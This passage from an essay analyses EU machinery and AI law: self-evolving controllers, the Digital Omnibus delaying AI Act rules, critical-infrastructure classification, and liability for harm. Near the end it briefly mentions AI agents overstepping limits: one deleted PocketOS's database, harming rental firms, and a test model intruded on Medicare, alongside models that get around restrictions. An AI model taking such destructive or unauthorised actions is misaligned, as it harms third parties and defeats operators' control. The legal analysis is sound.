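A manufacturer could also make the rule against exceeding the task easier to satisfy by defining the task so broadly that almost nothing falls outside it. A robot whose task is "moving objects" does not exceed that task by moving the wrong object. But the manufacturer has to assess the hazards of the whole intended use and of any misuse it could reasonably foresee, so a broad definition makes the risk assessment harder.

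The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Mahler infers that the term includes machine learning, but this leaves open whether it covers a controller that stopped learning before it was sold. The requirements for risk assessment refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after the machine reaches the market, which suggests that the term does not cover such a controller. On that reading, a robot with a fixed neural network would be subject only to the general rules on control systems and not to the ban on leaving the defined task, even though it can also go where it shouldn't.

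Even on a broad reading, the ban would do little to prevent needless releases by the low-tank controller at the hypothetical pumping station. The station's builders installed the river gate for the controller to open, so a needless release stays within the task unless the manufacturer's definition of the task includes when the gate may open. The Regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and its environmental requirements apply only to machines that spread pesticides and similar products. The manufacturer might therefore have to consider the risk of a release making swimmers ill, but not the risk of it killing fish.

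### Exclusions that affect waste handling

Article 2 excludes many kinds of machine, including some that handle waste.

| Machine | Does the Machinery Regulation apply? |
|---|---|
| Robot arm that sorts rubbish in a recycling plant | Yes |
| Driverless refuse lorry on public roads | Not to the vehicle itself, which falls under vehicle law |
| Bin lift and compactor mounted on that lorry | Yes |
| Robot that packs radioactive waste in a nuclear plant | Yes, unless compliance may undermine nuclear safety |
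| Software agent that plans collection routes | No, because it is not a machine or a safety component of one |

The refuse lorry therefore comes under two sets of rules. If its self-evolving bin lift swung outside its permitted space and hit a parked car, the lift would break the rule on movement space, but if the lorry drove down the wrong street, vehicle law would apply. The same exclusion covers driverless taxis such as Cruise's and Waymo's.

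Robots in nuclear facilities are excluded only where making them comply may undermine the installation's nuclear safety, although Mahler lists them among the excluded machines without this condition. An operator might argue that the supervision rule undermines safety, because a robot that cannot operate without its remote link could lose the link and block the only passage through a radioactive area. Otherwise, robots that handle nuclear waste have to meet the same requirements as robots that handle household waste.

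### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as *high-risk*. The requirements include risk management, event logs and effective human oversight. Until 2026, they were also due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

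Supporters of the change want to spare manufacturers duplicate work. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the whole machine. The aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, though EUROGIP adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice president, said the wider package would make innovation easier without lowering safety standards, according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*.

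The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues against the change in an article for Social Europe. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record to show the driver why. The ETUC objects that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will copy the Act's safeguards, and that manufacturers have no equivalent rules to follow until it does. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the ETUC points out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

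The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products, such as lifts and medical devices, to August 2028. Keeping machinery under the AI Act would not have protected the forklift driver's colleague any sooner unless the postponement had been dropped too, which weakens the concern about a gap before that date. The longer-term concern is whether the Commission's version will be as strong as the original.

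From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require the forklift in the example to record data on its safety decisions if its braking system counts as self-evolving. But the manufacturer has to keep this data only to prove compliance to the authorities, so the rule gives the driver no right to see it.

Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one AI Act standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery manufacturers to carry out risk assessments without waiting for standards, and to take account of current science and technology to avoid liability.

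### Water, energy and other infrastructure

A separate part of the AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The high-risk rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date won't move even if the standards are late again.

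Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, so a company that sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This later deadline could cover many water systems, depending on whether the utilities that run them count as public authorities.

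*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who expect companies to rush risky systems to market before the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption a loophole. A utility that buys a controller in 2027 may keep it for decades, so the exemption could matter more for infrastructure than for software that developers redesign every year.

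The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the critical infrastructure category narrowly. A system has to protect the infrastructure directly against physical harm to people or property, so one that only saves energy or money does not count. The operator must also be on its government's list of critical entities. The same system can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out. The table gives examples from the European Commission's guidance page, *Critical Infrastructure*.

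| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Adjustment of traffic lights to match traffic | Yes |
| Forecasts of electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect problems | No |

The boundary between high-risk systems and others is not always clear. The Commission's examples classify a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid and supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. A grid company could plausibly describe the same product either way.

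The hypothetical pumping station would probably fall outside the category. The AI Act's list covers the supply of water but does not mention sewage, and the Commission's example covers only overflows that affect drinking water. If nobody drinks from the river, the category does not protect the people who swim or fish in it.

A controller that also affects drinking water could still fall outside the rules if, like the one in Lisbon, its stated purpose is to save electricity. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of this definition could cover an energy-saving controller that can flood a street. But the Omnibus's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for optimisation, and the Commission's guidelines, drafted before the Omnibus became law, require a safety component to have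 a protective function. Regulators or courts will have to decide which reading prevails.

The guidelines also take account of independent backups that could prevent the harm. This rewards good engineering, since a controller backed by a reliable float switch is less dangerous. But backups can fail, as at West Point, so a regulator should ask for test results before accepting a backup as a reason to apply weaker rules.

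### Who pays for harm to others

Breaking a safety rule can lead to a fine or a recall, but an injured person who wants compensation needs a claim against a person or an organisation. For now, courts cannot order a robot or a software agent to pay, because it has no legal personality. Mahler notes that in 2017 the European Parliament questioned whether increasingly autonomous robots were still mere tools, and what this meant for liability.

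Under *product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Under *negligence*, the injured person has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

| Who may have to pay | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or developer | Product liability, sometimes negligence | A software fault sends a robot outside its mapped zone |
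| Deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work | Negligence | A depot removes the fence around a robot's working area |
| User, the person who sets the task | Negligence, often with the employer paying for an employee's mistake | A worker sends a robot across a yard full of visitors |

More than one party may be responsible for the same accident. For example, if a depot removed a fence because its robot kept stopping there, the depot may be responsible, but so may the manufacturer, which might have foreseen the removal and designed the robot not to run without the fence.

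The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective. A visitor injured by a robot operating outside its defined space could therefore rely on the breach of the rule on task and movement space, instead of having to explain what went wrong in the robot's software.

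An injured person may still have difficulty getting evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, but the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety-decision data only for the authorities. Mahler expects that other laws may complicate this restriction by requiring disclosure. The data may also have been deleted before a claim is brought, because manufacturers must keep it for only one year and an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim.

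The Directive is much less useful for the harm that software agents usually do. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The car rental companies that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would have no claim under it. They could rely on their contracts with PocketOS, but those may limit its liability. People with no contract would have to prove negligence, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Similar product liability rules would also be hard to apply to the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not sold it.

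Each EU country still sets its own rules on negligence. The Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A person harmed by an agent may therefore have to show what a careful company would have done, when courts have had little chance to decide this. A company will find it hard to argue that it took care if it gave an agent an administrator's token for a minor job, or left the agent running with nobody to answer its questions. The same would be true of a developer that knew its model tended to get around restrictions and sold it without a warning.

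Neither kind of claim helps much when a river is polluted, because nobody owns most of the fish. Public authorities have to act instead, as they did when they fined Thames Water. An operator that installs a learning controller should expect them to treat it the same way if the controller causes pollution.

In the United States, state law governs most claims of this kind, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Congress is considering three major proposals on advanced AI. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). People harmed by an agent they never used could then claim against the company that trained it. Developers would also have a stronger reason to train models to stop when they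 reach a restriction. But if the act exempted deployers from liability, they would have less reason to limit an agent's access.
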